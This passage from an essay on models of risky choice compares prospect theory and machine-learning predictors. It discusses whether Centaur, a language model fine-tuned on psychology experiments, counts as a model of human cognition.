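In their example, someone values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility with a suitably curved utility function can match this answer, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for every gamble. She then values a second gamble, which pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility with the same utility function predicts a little under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, even though the gamble pays at least $10.

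This is evidence that the economic theories contain something, perhaps quite modest, that holds from one gamble to the next. The midpoint rule, which uses neither utilities nor weights, would have predicted $15 and also beaten the tree. Part of the theories' advantage could therefore come simply from people valuing a gamble somewhere between its worst and best outcomes.

The forest also had very little to learn from. When Andrews and colleagues trained each method on three groups instead of one, the gap between the methods narrowed. A flexible method trained on enough different tasks might not have this weakness.

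### A language model trained on experiments

In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues used prediction as a way of finding explanations. They searched for theories of risky choice with neural networks, which they constrained so that a psychologist could read the resulting theory. Peterson's team saw "enormous potential for uncovering new cognitive and behavioral phenomena" in such methods, in a passage that Andrews and colleagues quote.

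Centaur is a harder case because nobody can find a theory by inspecting it. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) call it a foundation model of human cognition. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and trained it further on written descriptions of 160 psychology experiments on gambling, memory, learning and much else. The experiments included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. The researchers kept Llama's original parameters fixed and adjusted a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, so that the model would give a higher probability to whatever each participant did next.

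Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. They scored every model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual choices. Converted back, the scores give a typical probability for each test:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the added training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
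| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than the specialised models did, including a version of prospect theory, in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them.

The other tests used experiments that were not in the training data. One replaced the spaceships of a well-known learning task with magic carpets. In another, people chose repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs, though Centaur's training data already included similar tasks with two options and with more than three. The logic test departed further from the training data, since Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out logical reasoning. Centaur improved on Llama there, but we can't tell how close 19% is to the limit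 without a best achievable figure like the one from the Zurich table.

In most of these tests Centaur was given the participant's earlier choices, so it may partly have been continuing a pattern. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran it on three experiments in which it responded to its own earlier choices. In one, people differ in whether they plan ahead or repeat choices that were just rewarded, and many do some of each. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same mixture. A model of the average person would not have reproduced this variation, so the result answers an objection that applies to the median parameters of prospect theory.

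### Behaviour without cognition

Critics of Centaur mostly accept that it predicts well. *Not Even Wrong* and *Taming the Centaur(s)*, the two critical papers discussed here, object to calling it a model of cognition.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanism. On this view the same method could model almost any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not they came from people.

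In one test, Binz and colleagues put Centaur in the place of participants who had to predict another player's moves in simple economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time when the other player was human and 35% when it was an artificial agent with matching statistics. People had shown the same pattern. So the trained model is specific to human behaviour. But the critics' point is about the method, and a copy of Llama trained on the agent's moves might have learned to predict the agent just as well.

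A restrictiveness test could settle this. Researchers would invent participants who follow rules that no human follows, train copies of Llama on their choices, and see how well the copies predict those choices. If the copies did about as well as Centaur does with people, Centaur's accuracy would be evidence that human choices are regular, but not that the model produces them as people do.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a test of outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. It adds that Centaur's proponents assume functionalism, which defines mental states by their role, without arguing for it as Dietrich and List do.

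Even a functionalist should want more than matching outputs, though. Dietrich and List explained the cat's trip to the kitchen by a belief and a desire that come between the smell of food and the movement. Someone who thinks Centaur has memories in this sense should look for a part of it that stores the reward from the last choice, alter that part, and check whether the next choice changes as it would in a person who had misremembered the reward.

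Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the spaceship task with new stories, and it predicted them better than Llama's activity did. Centaur had not been trained on any brain data. This is the kind of independent check that realists ask for, but a weak one. A large language model's internal activity consists of thousands of numbers that reflect everything in the task, including the payoffs and the latest choice, and the brain responds to these too. Model activity and brain activity can therefore be correlated even if the model and the brain process the information quite differently.

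A more direct test would change the instructions in a way that should affect people's choices, unlike replacing spaceships with carpets. Suppose the instructions for a gambling task now say that the aim is to win as little as possible, and the rest of the text stays the same. People who read them will reverse most of their choices. If the model keeps predicting the old choices, it has learned what people usually do after text of this form, and its success with the original instructions was not evidence that it represents the task as people do.

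### Using a predictor nobody can read

For an instrumentalist who wants to predict what participants will do in a psychology experiment, Centaur is a better choice than the specialised models, including prospect theory. Instrumentalists judge models by how well they work, so it would be odd for them to reject Centaur because it contains no theory.

That conclusion covers only tasks like those in the tests. An insurer can learn little from Centaur's record in experiments about how well it would predict whether a household will spend its own money on flood insurance. The insurer could at least inspect an economic model's assumptions and see, for example, that the model leaves out what the neighbours do, but it can't easily inspect Centaur's 70 billion parameters. Hausman's reason for looking under the hood therefore holds even for someone who cares only about prediction.

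Dietrich and List argue that we should accept whatever our best theories of choice are committed to. This is awkward for realists if the best theory is the one that predicts best, because Centaur may now be a candidate, and nobody has shown that it contains anything like a preference. Realists can reply that Centaur isn't a theory, and that "best" should mean the best explanation. This seems right, but then accurate prediction can't by itself support the claim that utilities or probability weights are real.

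Centaur can still help a realist, because it shows where existing theories leave something out. If prospect theory gives a choice a 40% chance, Centaur gives it 80%, and most people make it, then prospect theory is missing some regularity. A psychologist can look for the cause and test it in an experiment. Binz and colleagues see guiding the development of theories as one of the main uses of such models. The table of average answers can serve the same purpose on a small scale. Prospect theory comes so close to it on the Zurich gambles that there is little point looking for a better formula there. It would be more useful to find out why one student values a gamble at 10 francs and another at 19.

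A pluralist can use both kinds of model if she has a rule for choosing between them. The results of Andrews and colleagues suggest one for predicting how people value gambles. If the people and the gambles are both like those already studied, a flexible method predicts slightly better. If only the people are new, the choice makes little difference. If the gambles are new, prospect theory is safer, especially when the earlier gambles were all alike. In three of the 44 groups, every gamble offered the same two prizes. When the models were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error in a new group was typically more than five times prospect theory's.

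The rule comes from methods that learned from one group at a time, and it may not hold for a model trained on 160 experiments. To find out, researchers could leave every risky-choice experiment from a dozen laboratories out of the model's training data, fit prospect theory to the remaining experiments, and compare how well the two predict people's choices in the excluded experiments.
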